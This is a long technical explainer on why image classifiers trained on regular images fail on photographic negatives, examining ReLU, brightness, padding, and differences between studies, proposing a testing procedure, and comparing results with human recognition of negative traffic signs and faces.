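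The experiment nearly isolates the effect of reversing the signs, but the average brightness may also have changed. After the change, a filter's response to a negative patch is z − Σw, which equals the original response, z, only if the weights sum to zero. Kuo avoids this problem in the proof by subtracting the image's mean brightness before the first layer. If the experiment did the same, the average brightness did not change, and the reversal alone lowered accuracy by about 62 percentage points. But the accuracies would also swap exactly if the pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and the average brightness would then still have changed.

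Kuo thinks the purpose of ReLU is to make a network sensitive to polarity. Without ReLU, a negative response times a negative weight would give the same product as a positive response times a positive weight, so the next layer could confuse a pattern with its opposite. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks via Feedforward Design* (2018) calls this the sign confusion problem. Kuo's example is a photograph of a white cat, whose negative shows a black cat and should count as a very different image. On this view, networks fail on negatives because of ReLU, which helps them distinguish regular images.

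The same arithmetic explains how a network can tolerate weak contrast and still fail on negatives. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2018), in *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?*, moved every pixel of 50,000 photographs towards mid-grey:

new value = (c/100)·x + (1 − c/100)/2

At a contrast c of 100% the image is unchanged, and at 0% it is uniform grey. They tested levels from 1% to 100%, but the formula also works for negative values, and −100% gives 1 − x, the negative image. Four of their eight networks kept most of their accuracy down to 40% contrast, and one of these, Inception-V3, did so down to about 15%.

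If a filter's weights sum to zero and it has no bias, halving the contrast halves its responses without changing their signs, so the same filters remain active at the same edges. The signs change only when c passes zero. Real filters follow this rule only roughly. Across the eleven contrast levels, the most active first-layer filter stayed the same at 63% to 94% of positions, depending on the network. With ideal filters, it would have stayed the same at every position.

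None of this makes failure on negatives inevitable for a CNN with ReLU. Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi (2021), in *PowerLinear Activation Functions with application to the first layer of CNNs*, trained an 18-layer network, ResNet-18, on MNIST and on grey versions of SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.48% on regular digits to 11.36% on negatives. On SVHN it fell only from 94.51% to 92.92%. House numbers come in both polarities, some dark on light and some light on dark, so the SVHN network had to learn a set of weights that worked for both. The MNIST digits gave training no reason to find one. (The researchers' main subject was a different activation function, which removes the difference altogether.)

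### Average brightness

A negative also differs from a regular image in its average brightness. If μ is the mean pixel value of the regular images, the mean of the negatives is 1 − μ. Colour datasets have a separate μ for red, green and blue. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) lists μ for all three datasets, and *Always-Sparse Training by Growing Connections with Guided Stochastic Exploration* (2024) gives the same values for CIFAR-10.

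| Dataset | Mean of regular images | Mean of negatives |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| GTSRB | 0.34, 0.31, 0.32 | 0.66, 0.69, 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.55 |

Inversion shifts the mean brightness of MNIST across most of the range but barely changes the mean of CIFAR-10. These are averages over whole datasets, and a single photograph can change much more. For example, a night scene with a mean of 0.2 has a mean of 0.8 after inversion.

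To see how the change in brightness affects a filter, write each pixel as the mean plus a deviation, x = μ + d. The response then changes by

z* − z = (1 − 2μ)Σw − 2w·d

The first term comes from the change in average brightness and is zero for a filter whose weights sum to zero. For other filters it can be large on MNIST, where 1 − 2μ is about 0.74. For example, the filter (+1, +1) without a bias outputs 0 on the black background of a regular digit and 2 on the white background of its negative. The second term comes from the reversal of light and dark around the mean, and it affects every filter that responds to the pattern.

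The effect can be much larger in an MLP, where each hidden unit has a weight for all 784 pixels. If the weights average only 0.01, they add up to 7.84, and the change in brightness alone raises the unit's input by about 5.8. A unit that was active for only some of the training digits could then be active for every negative. This may partly explain why MLPs do so badly on negatives, but the weights in this calculation are invented, and none of the experiments on MLPs tested this explanation.

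Standard preprocessing does not undo the inversion. Researchers commonly subtract the mean of the training images from each pixel and divide by their standard deviation, which is about 0.31 for MNIST. But they use the same two numbers for every image, so the background of a regular digit becomes −0.42 and the background of a negative becomes 2.82. Scaling the pixel values to run from −1 to 1, as Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi did, does not help either, because inversion still moves the MNIST mean from about −0.74 to 0.74. Their network's accuracy of 11.36% on negatives is almost exactly what a program that always answers "1" would score, so it may have assigned nearly all the negatives to a single class.

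*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) provides some evidence that brightness matters. It points out that adding a constant to every pixel has no effect on a CNN whose filters sum to zero, and tests this with Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many possible sets of weights. Favouring sets in which the sums of the first-layer filters were close to zero significantly improved accuracy on MNIST digits with added brightness or fog, but not on digits with random noise. The digits kept their polarity, so the result shows that a change in brightness can reduce accuracy by itself, but not how much of the accuracy lost on negatives is due to brightness.

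The differences between the datasets only partly support brightness as an explanation. CIFAR-10 has the smallest change in mean brightness and the smallest loss of accuracy, as expected if brightness matters. But the networks lost a larger share of their accuracy on GTSRB than on MNIST, even though the mean changes about half as much for GTSRB. The number and similarity of GTSRB's classes could explain this, so the comparison does not rule out an effect of brightness.

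A direct test would apply the two parts of inversion separately. Replacing each pixel x with 2μ − x reverses light and dark but keeps the mean, and adding 1 − 2μ to each pixel of a regular image changes the mean but keeps the polarity. Some of the resulting values would lie outside the range from 0 to 1. A network can process them, but they would also be unlike its training data.

### Zero padding

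A 3 × 3 filter centred on a pixel at the edge of an image extends one pixel beyond it. Many networks fill the missing positions with zeros, which is called zero padding, to keep the output grid the same size as the input. If 0 represents black, this puts a black frame around the image.

Zero padding puts a black frame around the image, which is invisible around a regular MNIST digit because the background is also black. A negative digit has a white background, so the values jump from 0 to 1 along all four sides. At the left border, the filter (−1, +1) receives a 0 from the padding and a 1 from the image and outputs 1, its strongest possible response. With a 3 × 3 filter, this false edge affects 108 of the 784 positions in a 28 × 28 grid. Later layers usually pad their inputs with zeros too, so they can add more false edges wherever the white background has produced nonzero outputs.

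The size of the step depends on the preprocessing. After pixels are standardized with the MNIST mean and standard deviation, a padding value of zero no longer represents black. A regular digit then has a faint frame with a step of 0.42, while a negative has a frame with a step of 2.82. CIFAR-10 photographs usually have some content at their edges, so networks trained on them have already processed frames of many strengths. The false edge should therefore matter less for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, though this is also an inference.

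The networks that scored poorly on MNIST negatives almost certainly used padding. In the LeNet-5 that Hosseini and colleagues describe, two rounds of 5 × 5 filters and pooling would shrink an unpadded 28 × 28 image to 4 × 4, too small for the third layer of 5 × 5 filters. The network in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* has six layers of 3 × 3 filters and three pooling layers, and its last filters would not fit without padding either. Any padding added before inversion would have turned white with the background, but padding inside a network is always added after inversion.

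Networks use the zeros at the border. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) describes five-layer networks trained with different kinds of padding, and a small additional network that predicted each pixel's horizontal position from their internal signals. The correlation between the predicted and true positions was 0.41 with zero padding and 0.20 with no padding. Padding that repeats the outermost pixels gave only 0.22, because it creates little or no edge at the border.

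In another experiment, the researchers placed CIFAR-10 photographs at random positions on a large canvas and trained a separate network for each canvas colour. On the largest white canvas, accuracy was 79.7% with zero padding and only 24.9% without it. A strong black-to-white edge around the image can therefore help a network that was trained with one. If the edge around a negative digit lowers accuracy, this is probably because no such edge occurred in training.

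Padding cannot be the only cause of the failure on negatives, since MLPs have none and did worse than the CNNs. It may not be a major cause either. Kuo used MNIST images of 32 × 32 pixels, a size at which LeNet-5 needs no padding, and inverted every pixel, including those at the border. Accuracy on the negatives was still less than three percentage points higher than Hosseini and colleagues found. The two networks may have differed in other ways, so a better test would use a single network and pad the negatives with ones instead of zeros.

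## Why do studies of MNIST negatives disagree, and how should the test be run?

CNNs trained on regular MNIST digits have scored from 6.68% to 47.64% on negatives, although they all label about 99% of regular digits correctly. The lowest and highest scores come from networks of nominally the same design. Preprocessing can cause a gap this large, and chance differences between training runs can account for part of it.

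| Source | Date | Network | Regular accuracy | Negative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuo | 2016 | LeNet-5 | 98.94% | 37.36% |
| Hosseini and Poovendran | March 2017 | Two convolutional layers | 99.20% | 6.68% |
| A blogger's replication | April 2017 | Two convolutional layers | 99.10% | 47.64% |
| Hosseini and colleagues | August 2017 | LeNet-5 | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* | 2018 | Six convolutional layers, no batch normalization | not given | 12.2% |
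| The same | 2018 | Six convolutional layers, batch normalization | 99.5% | 28.3% |
| Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi | 2021 | ResNet-18 | 99.48% | 11.36% |
| *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* | 2021 | Plain CNN | 99.1% | 29.0% |

Accuracy on regular images differs by at most 0.6 percentage points across the results, while accuracy on negatives differs by as much as 41. The 2018 figures are averages over five runs, the 29.0% is an average over six, and the others appear to come from single runs.

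### The March 2017 version

Hosseini and Poovendran posted their paper on 20 March 2017. They used the same network design for MNIST and GTSRB, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters, a max-pooling layer, two fully connected layers of 200 units and a softmax layer. They shrank the traffic signs to 28 × 28 greyscale images and applied histogram equalization, which spreads an image's brightness values roughly evenly between black and white.

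They also trained networks on adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network misclassify them. ε is the most that any pixel may change, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | MNIST regular | MNIST negative | GTSRB regular | GTSRB negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular images only | 99.20% | 6.68% | 95.63% | 4.39% |
| With adversarial examples, ε = 0.05 | 99.34% | 6.72% | 98.08% | 7.07% |
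| ε = 0.1 | 98.30% | 3.89% | 97.39% | 8.44% |
| ε = 0.2 | 98.77% | 6.24% | 94.55% | 11.12% |
| ε = 0.5 | 98.74% | 16.69% | 94.80% | 13.54% |

Accuracy on negatives rose with every increase in ε for traffic signs, but only the largest value helped on MNIST. A change of 0.5 can turn both black and white pixels mid-grey, so at ε = 0.5 the network may have trained on digits with almost no contrast. This could have made the network less dependent on polarity, but the paper includes no test of this.

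The regular accuracies come from test images, and the negative accuracies come from negatives of the training images. If anything, this should make the negatives easier, because the network was trained on the regular versions. The effect is probably small, because in 2018 the same group reported 29.1% accuracy on negatives of the MNIST training images and 28.3% on negatives of the test images.

Hosseini and Poovendran's MNIST result is too low for random guessing. They concluded that accuracy had dropped to the level of random classification, which they put at 10% for MNIST and 2.33% for GTSRB, and that the networks possibly only memorize their inputs. But a classifier that ignores the image would score, on average, at least the share of the rarest digit, 5, which makes up 9.0% of the training images according to the counts in *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions*.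 With tens of thousands of images, luck would typically move the score by only 0.1 or 0.2 points. A network that scores 6.68%, or 3.89%, must still be responding to the digit, but in a way that favours wrong answers.

The version of 7 August 2017 has a milder title and tests different networks, this time on negatives of the test images. Hosseini and colleagues no longer describe the predictions as random. They call negative accuracy "significantly lower" than regular accuracy and say that LeNet-5 partially recognises negative digits. They also changed the chance level for GTSRB from 2.33% to 3.76%. They still hold that current training methods push networks to memorize. Accuracy on MNIST negatives rose from 6.68% to 34.65%, but the cause can't be determined from the two versions because the network and the test images changed together.

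### The replication

In April 2017 a blogger rebuilt the March network in Keras, a software library for neural networks. The paper had left several details open, so the blogger assumed ReLU after each convolution, 2 × 2 pooling and the Adam optimizer, a common method of adjusting the weights. After 20 epochs of training on all 60,000 training images, the network scored 99.10% on regular test digits and 47.64% on their negatives. The blogger thought the result somewhat supported the claim that networks fail on negatives, though not to the degree the paper claimed.

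The blogger then tried to reproduce the adversarially trained network with ε = 0.5, but mistook adversarial examples for training images with noise added, so the code added a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to each pixel. Real adversarial examples are made by using the network's weights to choose whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

Adversarial changes have a much larger effect than random ones even when ε is the same. Suppose a unit has n inputs, each with a weight of size m. An adversarial change moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the unit's sum, so the sum grows by εnm. Random changes mostly cancel, so their typical effect is only εm√(n/3). The adversarial effect is √(3n) times as large, or about 48 times for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

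With noise, accuracy on negatives rose from 47.64% to 54.97%. This neither confirms nor contradicts the 16.69% in the March paper, because the training was different. The seven-point gain could also be due to chance, since each figure comes from a single run.

### When 1 − X and −X are the same test

The blogger also reversed the sign of every pixel value, giving −X instead of 1 − X. The network trained on regular digits labelled only 13.49% of these images correctly. Both tests used the same trained weights, so the 34-point difference comes entirely from the input.

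The pixel values ran from 0 to 1. On that scale, −X leaves the black background at 0 and changes a white stroke from 1 to −1, which is darker than black and does not occur in any image file. On other scales, −X can be an ordinary negative. If preprocessing subtracts m from each pixel and divides by s, the network receives z = (x − m)/s. Inverting the image first gives

z* = (1 − x − m)/s = −z + (1 − 2m)/s

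Reversing the sign of z therefore produces a negative only if m is 0.5. Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi meet this condition because they scaled their pixels to the range −1 to 1, and they describe inversion as negating the values. CERN's *Classifier for the MNIST dataset using PyTorch* uses the mean and standard deviation of MNIST, 0.1307 and 0.3081, which makes the extra term 2.40. The table gives the values of a black background and a white stroke, in that order.

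| Scale | Regular digit | Inverted before scaling | Sign reversed after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| −1 to 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| MNIST mean and deviation | −0.42, 2.82 | 2.82, −0.42 | 0.42, −2.82 |

In the last row, reversing the sign hardly changes the background but makes the stroke far darker than anything in the training data. A paper that describes the digits only as "negated" could mean either test.

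ReLU may explain why the blogger's network did worse on −X. For example, a filter (+1, +1) without a bias gives 1.1 on the patch (0.2, 0.9). It gives 0.9 on 1 − X, but −1.1 on −X, which ReLU turns into 0. Filters that measure brightness can therefore pass on some information about 1 − X, but they output 0 for −X. The blogger did not examine the filters, so this is a guess.

### Differences between runs

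A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. It has little effect on accuracy on regular images. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports a gap of 1.82 percentage points between the best and worst of 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10.

Accuracy varies much more between runs on negatives than on regular digits. *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* reports 99.1 ± 0.2% on regular digits and 29.0 ± 10.1% on negatives for six runs of the plain CNN. The paper calls the number after the ± a standard deviation "computed with a confidence level of 99.9%", which is ambiguous. If it is an ordinary standard deviation, the range within two standard deviations of the mean is about 9% to 49%, which includes every negative accuracy in the first table except 6.68%.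 If it is the margin of a 99.9% confidence interval for the mean, the standard deviation is only about 3.6 points, the range shrinks to 22% to 36%, and several of the reported figures would need another explanation.

Large variation is unsurprising, because many sets of weights fit the regular digits equally well and nothing in training favours those that also work on negatives. Even the order of the training images can matter. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes networks that learned to judge whether two shapes were the same. All runs of a given model started from identical weights and differed only in how the training images were batched. For two of the best models, most of the five runs did well on three unfamiliar test sets, but one or two did much worse on all three. An average would describe neither group, so it is better to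 report each run separately.

### What a single score can hide

ResNet-18's 11.36% accuracy corresponds to 1,136 correct predictions, one more than the number of ones in the test set. This suggests that the network classified nearly every negative as a 1, but a network that spread its predictions over all ten digits could reach the same total. A confusion matrix would distinguish the two cases, because nearly constant predictions would fall almost entirely in one column.

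It can also reveal the rule behind an accuracy score that looks like partial success. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) inverted the digits 0 to 4 in the MNIST training set, left 5 to 9 unchanged, and tested the network on both versions of all ten digits. The network consistently assigned images with a white background to 0–4 and images with a black background to 5–9. It classified most fours on a black background as nines and most threes as fives, and the reverse errors occurred on white backgrounds.

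A network that always followed this rule would first sort the images by background and then use shape to choose among the remaining five digits. It could label at most 49% of regular test digits and 51% of negatives correctly. A reader who saw only those figures might wrongly conclude that it recognised half the digits in each version.

### A procedure for the test

These problems suggest the following order of work:

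1. Put the pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, invert them, and only then apply any further scaling. Decimal images in torchvision, the image library of the PyTorch software, should already lie between 0 and 1, and PyTorch's *invert* is a ready-made function for grey or colour images. In CERN's MNIST code, the inversion would go between the conversion to this scale and the subtraction of the mean.
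2. Look at some of the negatives and check their lowest and highest values. Eight-bit whole numbers wrap round when they fall below zero, so applying 1 − v to them turns 0 into 1 and 255 into 2. The background and the white strokes both come out nearly black, leaving little more than an outline where the edges of the strokes were grey, so the network could fail for the wrong reason.
3. Train with several seeds, keep the network design and training length fixed, and test every run on the same negatives of the test images. CERN's code sets one seed, which makes a result repeatable but does not show how much it varies.
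4. For each run, report both accuracies, a confusion matrix for each version of the images and the divergence between the two sets of outputs.

The divergence in the last step measures something that accuracy omits. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so a network can keep the right label on a negative while becoming much less sure of it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities. If P(X) is the list of class probabilities for a regular image and P(1 − X) the list for its negative, then

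D = Σ P(X)ᵢ ln( P(X)ᵢ / P(1 − X)ᵢ )

where the sum runs over the classes. D is zero if the two lists are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a regular image the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the first class is correct.

| Output on the negative | Prediction | D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | Right | 0 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | Right | 0.55 |
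| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | Wrong | 2.46 |

In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, the Washington group averaged D over all pairs of regular and negative digits and tracked it during training. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of average for rotation, background brightness and stroke thickness, but computed it separately for each class, over 30 trained classifiers per method. They found that networks were less invariant on classes with few training images, which an average over the whole dataset would have obscured.

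The measure also has weaknesses. A network that gives every image the same output has a divergence of zero and is useless, so D means little without the accuracies. D also has no upper limit. If a network is certain of a digit and gives the same class a probability of one in ten billion on the negative, that pair alone adds about 23 to the sum, and a few such pairs can dominate the average. Finally, D depends on the order of the two lists. In the second row of the table, starting from the negative gives 0.75 instead of 0.55. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018), which proposes such divergences for detecting a classifier's errors, mentions the Jensen–Shannon divergence as a symmetric alternative, which compares each list with the average of the two. It gives 0.15 for the second row in either order and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

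### Controls for brightness and colour

Reversed polarity is not necessarily the cause of a low score on negatives, because other changes to an image can also lower accuracy a great deal. On MNIST, changing the background colour is enough. The digits remain recognisable, since classifiers trained with recoloured backgrounds scored above 99% on such images in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification* reports a similar drop for photographs of objects under six kinds of lighting. A CNN trained under one kind scored 88.4% under that lighting but between 46.4% and 86.2% under the other five, although none of the images were inverted.

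For MNIST, a series of four tests at half contrast can separate polarity from background brightness while keeping all values between 0 and 1.

| Pixel value | Background | Stroke | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| 0.5 + x/2 | 0.5 | 1 | Brighter by 0.5 |
| 0.5 − x/2 | 0.5 | 0 | Polarity reversed |
| 1 − x/2 | 1 | 0.5 | Brighter by 0.5 |

The last row is the exact negative of the first. If accuracy falls mostly between the second and third rows, polarity is the main cause, since the background stays the same and the average brightness changes by only about 0.13. If it falls mostly at the other two steps, brightness matters more. Padding should match the background in every row, or the brightness steps will also add a false edge around the image. Accuracy on the first row is the baseline, because halving the contrast may cause some errors.

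Two of the 2017 results suggest that reversing polarity, or swapping light and dark, can defeat a network without much change in average brightness, although neither study set out to test this. The blogger's network did worse on −X than on 1 − X, even though −X moved the average pixel value only from 0.13 to −0.13, while 1 − X moved it to 0.87. In the March paper, accuracy on traffic signs fell from 95.63% on the original images to 4.39% on their negatives. Those images had been histogram-equalized, which gives an image an average brightness of about 0.5, so their negatives had about the same average.

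Colour images need a further control because inversion also replaces each hue with its complement. The simplest control is to train and test on grey versions, as Hosseini and colleagues did for GTSRB. This removes hue, so we cannot use it to test how a network trained in colour responds to a change of hue. Testing that requires splitting the inversion into two parts. Let M be the sum of a pixel's largest and smallest colour values, which is 0.9 for the dull orange (0.8, 0.5, 0.1).

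| Test | New value of each channel | Dull orange becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Hue only | M − x | (0.1, 0.4, 0.8), a blue |
| Lightness only | x + 1 − M | (0.9, 0.6, 0.2), a lighter orange |
| Both | 1 − x | (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), the negative |

Applying the first two changes in sequence gives exactly the negative. A grey pixel has M = 2x, so the hue change has no effect on it and the lightness change inverts it fully. Testing one trained network on all three versions would show whether the hue change or the lightness change reduces its accuracy more.

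Lightness here means M/2, which only roughly matches what people see. Pure yellow looks much lighter than pure blue, but both have M = 1, so the lightness test leaves both unchanged and an edge between them would keep its polarity. The CIELAB colour system has a lightness scale closer to human vision, but inverting it while keeping the hue can produce colours that a screen cannot display. Clipping those to the nearest displayable colours would change the image again.

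## How well do people recognise negative images?

People recognise negative traffic signs almost as well as regular ones, and they seem to have little trouble with negatives of most other objects. Faces are the main exception. In several experiments, people could name only about half as many familiar faces in negatives as in regular photographs. Networks lose more accuracy than people on both signs and faces, but people have far more varied visual experience.

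### The traffic-sign experiment

Hosseini and colleagues gave 10 people a mix of regular and negative GTSRB test images, in colour and in grey. The participants had a chart with representative images of the signs and assigned each test image to a class. They did not know that some of the images would be negatives.

| Images | Regular accuracy | Negative accuracy | Errors on regular images | Errors on negatives |
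|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 98.48% | 97.31% | 1.52% | 2.69% |
| Grey | 98.00% | 96.41% | 2.00% | 3.59% |

In both colour and grey, people made about 1.8 times as many errors on negatives as on regular images, but this was only one or two extra errors per hundred images. The network trained on colour signs matched people on regular images but made about 60 times as many errors on negatives as on regular images, with an accuracy of only 12.66%.

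The paper does not report how many images each person saw, how long they had to answer, or how much the ten people differed. Without the number of answers, it is unclear whether the small loss is real. If p and q are two accuracies, each measured on n independent answers, the standard error of their difference is

√((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n)

The difference between the two colour accuracies reaches twice this error only when n is about 1,200, or 120 answers from each person for each version. The experiment would probably need more answers than that, because answers from the same person are not fully independent. The difference between people and networks is much more certain, since sampling error could not plausibly explain a gap of 85 percentage points.

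The paper also has no breakdown of the errors by sign. People may have confused one speed limit with another, or had trouble with small, dark images in which the symbol was barely visible in either version.

Hosseini and colleagues claim that people can classify negatives of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. This is plausible, but they based it on everyday experience and did not test anyone. Phillips, in *Why are faces hard to recognize in photographic negative?*, likewise treats it as common knowledge that printed words and geometric shapes are easy to recognise in negative. Traffic signs consist mostly of geometric shapes, digits and simple symbols, so people can probably recognise their negatives easily.

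### Is the comparison with networks fair?

People and networks chose from the same set of signs, so neither had to name an unknown object. Hosseini and colleagues call this a closed-world experiment. Most other conditions favoured people.

The chart let people treat the task as matching, because they could compare a negative with each sign on it and look for the same outline and symbol. The network had no such examples during the test, only the weights it had learned from regular images.

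People also have a lifetime of experience reading both dark print on pale paper and pale letters on dark signs, so they can recognise a 50 in either polarity. The network's training images showed each sign in only one polarity, because a sign's design determines which parts are lighter. The network also had no separate training on digits, and its labels did not indicate that the signs for 50 and 80 km/h both show numbers.

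People have another advantage over the network because they can adapt during a test. Someone who sees a few signs with cyan borders may realise that the colours are reversed and start to ignore the colours. The network's weights stay fixed, so it processes the last negative in the same way as the first. Hosseini and colleagues do not report early and late answers separately, so the effect of this adaptation is unknown.

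The network had the advantage of having trained on an average of about 730 images of each sign, including dark and distant views. A participant who had never driven in Germany might have known some signs only from the chart.

The experiment therefore compares adults who have seen many kinds of images with a network trained only on regular traffic signs. The test of the network depends on the signs staying recognisable after inversion, and the experiment gives good evidence that they do. But it can't show whether people learn in a way that generalises better, because their training was so different from the network's.

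Hosseini and colleagues argue that people recognise negative images by using shape and elimination. They drew a plain diamond, an inverted triangle and an octagon, and argue that people can easily match each to a traffic sign because only one sign on the chart has that shape. In their view, people notice that the colour information is missing and look for the feature that best separates one class from the others. They also cite evidence that people prefer to group objects by shape rather than colour. A network, in contrast, applies the same learned filters to every image and picks the class that the result most resembles.

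The three drawings illustrate this explanation but do not test it, and the paper reports no answers to them. Ruling out signs by their outline also identifies only three of the 43. Most of the others are discs or upright triangles, so people must also recognise the symbol inside. This may not require much reasoning, since Stallkamp and colleagues' linear classifier identified most signs from edge directions alone, without polarity. People could do well on negatives simply because their visual system also uses edge information that does not depend on polarity.

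A fairer experiment would teach people and networks the same invented symbols in one polarity, then test both on negatives without a chart. People would still have their general visual experience but could not rely on knowing digits or road signs. Showing each image briefly would limit deliberate reasoning, and analysing each person's first few negatives separately would show how well they did before they had time to adapt.

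The opposite approach is to give the network a small set of labelled examples to use as a chart. Hosseini and colleagues suggest doing this with Matching Networks, which classify a new image by comparing it with the examples. This would help only if the network's internal representation of a negative were still closer to that of the correct sign than to that of any other sign.

### Faces and other objects

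Psychologists have studied negatives mainly using faces. In *The role of surface pigmentation for recognition revealed by contrast reversal*, Vuong, Peissig and colleagues (2005) credit Galper with first showing, in 1970, that faces are harder to recognise in negative. In 1972, Phillips asked 16 students to name well-known men from photographs. Each student saw four faces in each of four versions and had up to 15 seconds per face. The table gives the average number of faces named out of four.

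| Photograph | Regular | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with greys | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Black and white only | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Printed words contain few greys and faces contain many, so perhaps people find it difficult to reverse a large range of greys. Phillips used the black-and-white versions to test this. If the explanation were right, removing the greys should have removed most of the difficulty. Removing them made faces harder to recognise in general, but the loss from inversion hardly changed, from 1.4 faces to 1.3.

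Negation seems to affect recognition of other objects much less. *Recognition of non face objects, designed to require the same stimulus processing* (Nederhouser, Mangini and Biederman) describes a 1997 experiment by Subramaniam and Biederman. People saw two images in succession and judged whether both showed the same face or chair. They did worse on faces when one image was regular and the other negative, but not on chairs. The chairs were as similar to one another as the faces were, on a measure that compares edge-filter outputs, so they were not simply easier to tell apart.

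Chairs have distinct parts, while faces are smooth surfaces that differ in small details of shape and colouring. Nederhouser and colleagues therefore made smooth, tooth-like blobs that varied similarly, with surface textures generated from photographs of faces. People saw a blob and then chose the matching one from a set. Reversing the contrast between the sample and the choices had little effect. According to Vuong and colleagues, reversal did not impair performance in the blob experiments even after extensive practice.

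Vuong and colleagues did find that Greebles, computer-generated figures with a body and several protruding parts, were harder to recognise in negative. They showed pairs of faces to 20 people and pairs of Greebles to another 20, for a fraction of a second per image, and asked whether each pair showed the same individual. Some versions had pigmentation, meaning light and dark markings on the surface. Others had a uniform surface, so all differences in brightness came from the lighting. The table gives accuracy on pairs that showed the same individual.

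| Images | Same polarity | Opposite polarity |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, pigmented | 90% | 68% |
| Faces, uniform | 92% | 76% |
| Greebles, pigmented | 94% | 83% |
| Greebles, uniform | 94% | 91% |

These figures may exaggerate the effect, because two images of opposite polarity look different and people may answer "different" more often as a result. Vuong and colleagues corrected for this with d′, which is the probit of the share of matching pairs that people called "same" minus the probit of the share of non-matching pairs that they called "same". A higher d′ means people could better distinguish matching from non-matching pairs.

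On this measure, performance still fell more for faces than for Greebles. The researchers also report a significant drop for pigmented Greebles but not for uniform ones. This contrast is doubtful, because calculating d′ from the average accuracies in the paper gives a drop of 0.34 for pigmented Greebles and 0.35 for uniform ones. For faces, the same calculation gives 0.85 and 0.49, close to the published averages of 0.84 and 0.51. The Greeble results are therefore evidence that inversion can affect objects other than faces, but only weak evidence that pigmentation increases the effect for them.

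Other researchers also disagree about how much contrast reversal affects object recognition. *Contrast-invariant object recognition from active sensation* (Rentschler, Osman and Jüttner, 2009) cites the Greeble experiment as an example of little or no effect. But *Recognition of familiar objects is impaired by contrast reversal* (Preissig, Vuong and colleagues, 2003), a conference poster, reported that reversal impaired recognition of familiar objects too.

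Faces may suffer most because people have far more practice telling faces apart than chairs. Vuong and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which people trained to recognise Greebles named negative ones more slowly than novices did, as this explanation predicts. The blob experiments are evidence against this explanation, but Vuong and colleagues object that the participants had only completed many trials and did not have to reach the level of performance that usually defines an expert.

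Most of these experiments asked people to match two images. Someone can match two chairs without knowing what a chair is, but a CIFAR-10 classifier has to assign a single image to a class. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape*, used a task closer to classification. People saw a computer-generated face for a fifth of a second and chose whether it was a human or a monkey. Other people chose between a camel and an elephant. All the figures were plain grey and appeared at different sizes and angles against photographic backgrounds.

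Reversing the contrast lowered people's performance more on faces than on the camels and elephants. The difference was statistically significant, but it is based on only one human face, one macaque face and two animal models. The face results also came from only four people, who each completed about 8,000 trials.

Marmosets, which are small monkeys, also did the face task, and contrast reversal affected them more than it affected people. Three of the four marmosets each completed more than 100,000 trials with the same 302 images, but their overall results were still worse on negatives despite this long exposure. Jeon and colleagues did not test marmosets on reversed camels and elephants, so the effect in marmosets may not be specific to faces.

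### Expression, shading and pigmentation

A negative face has the same outlines as the regular one, so researchers have looked for other information that making a negative removes or makes misleading. Galper suggested facial expression, which informal reports described as hard to read in a negative. Later experiments contradicted this. Harris, Young and Andrews (2014), in *Brain regions involved in processing facial identity and expression are differentially selective*, showed people pairs of faces and asked either whether the person was the same or whether the expression was the same. People made more errors about identity when both faces were negative, and even more when only one was, but their judgements of expression hardly changed.

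The two tasks used the same pictures, so how well people recognise negatives depends on what they have to recognise as well as on the kind of object in the image. Harris and colleagues explain the result by the information each task needs. Expressions change the shape of the mouth, eyes and brows, and a negative keeps those edges. Recognising identity depends more on patterns of light and dark across the skin, which a negative reverses.

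These patterns come partly from shading. People tend to assume that light comes from above, and use shading to judge the shape of a surface. A matte surface's brightness is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the direction it faces and the direction of the light. The table gives the brightness of three parts of a face lit from in front, with the light about 37 degrees above the viewer's line of sight. It also gives their brightness in the negative and under a light equally far below the line of sight.

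| Part of the face | Lit from above | Negative | Lit from below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted 45° upwards | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Facing the viewer | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Tilted 45° downwards | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

In the negative, the part that tilts downward is brightest and the part that tilts upward is darkest, as under light from below. Someone who assumes light from above may therefore misjudge the shape. But the negative differs from an image lit from below, because the part facing the viewer becomes dark in the negative and stays bright under light from below.

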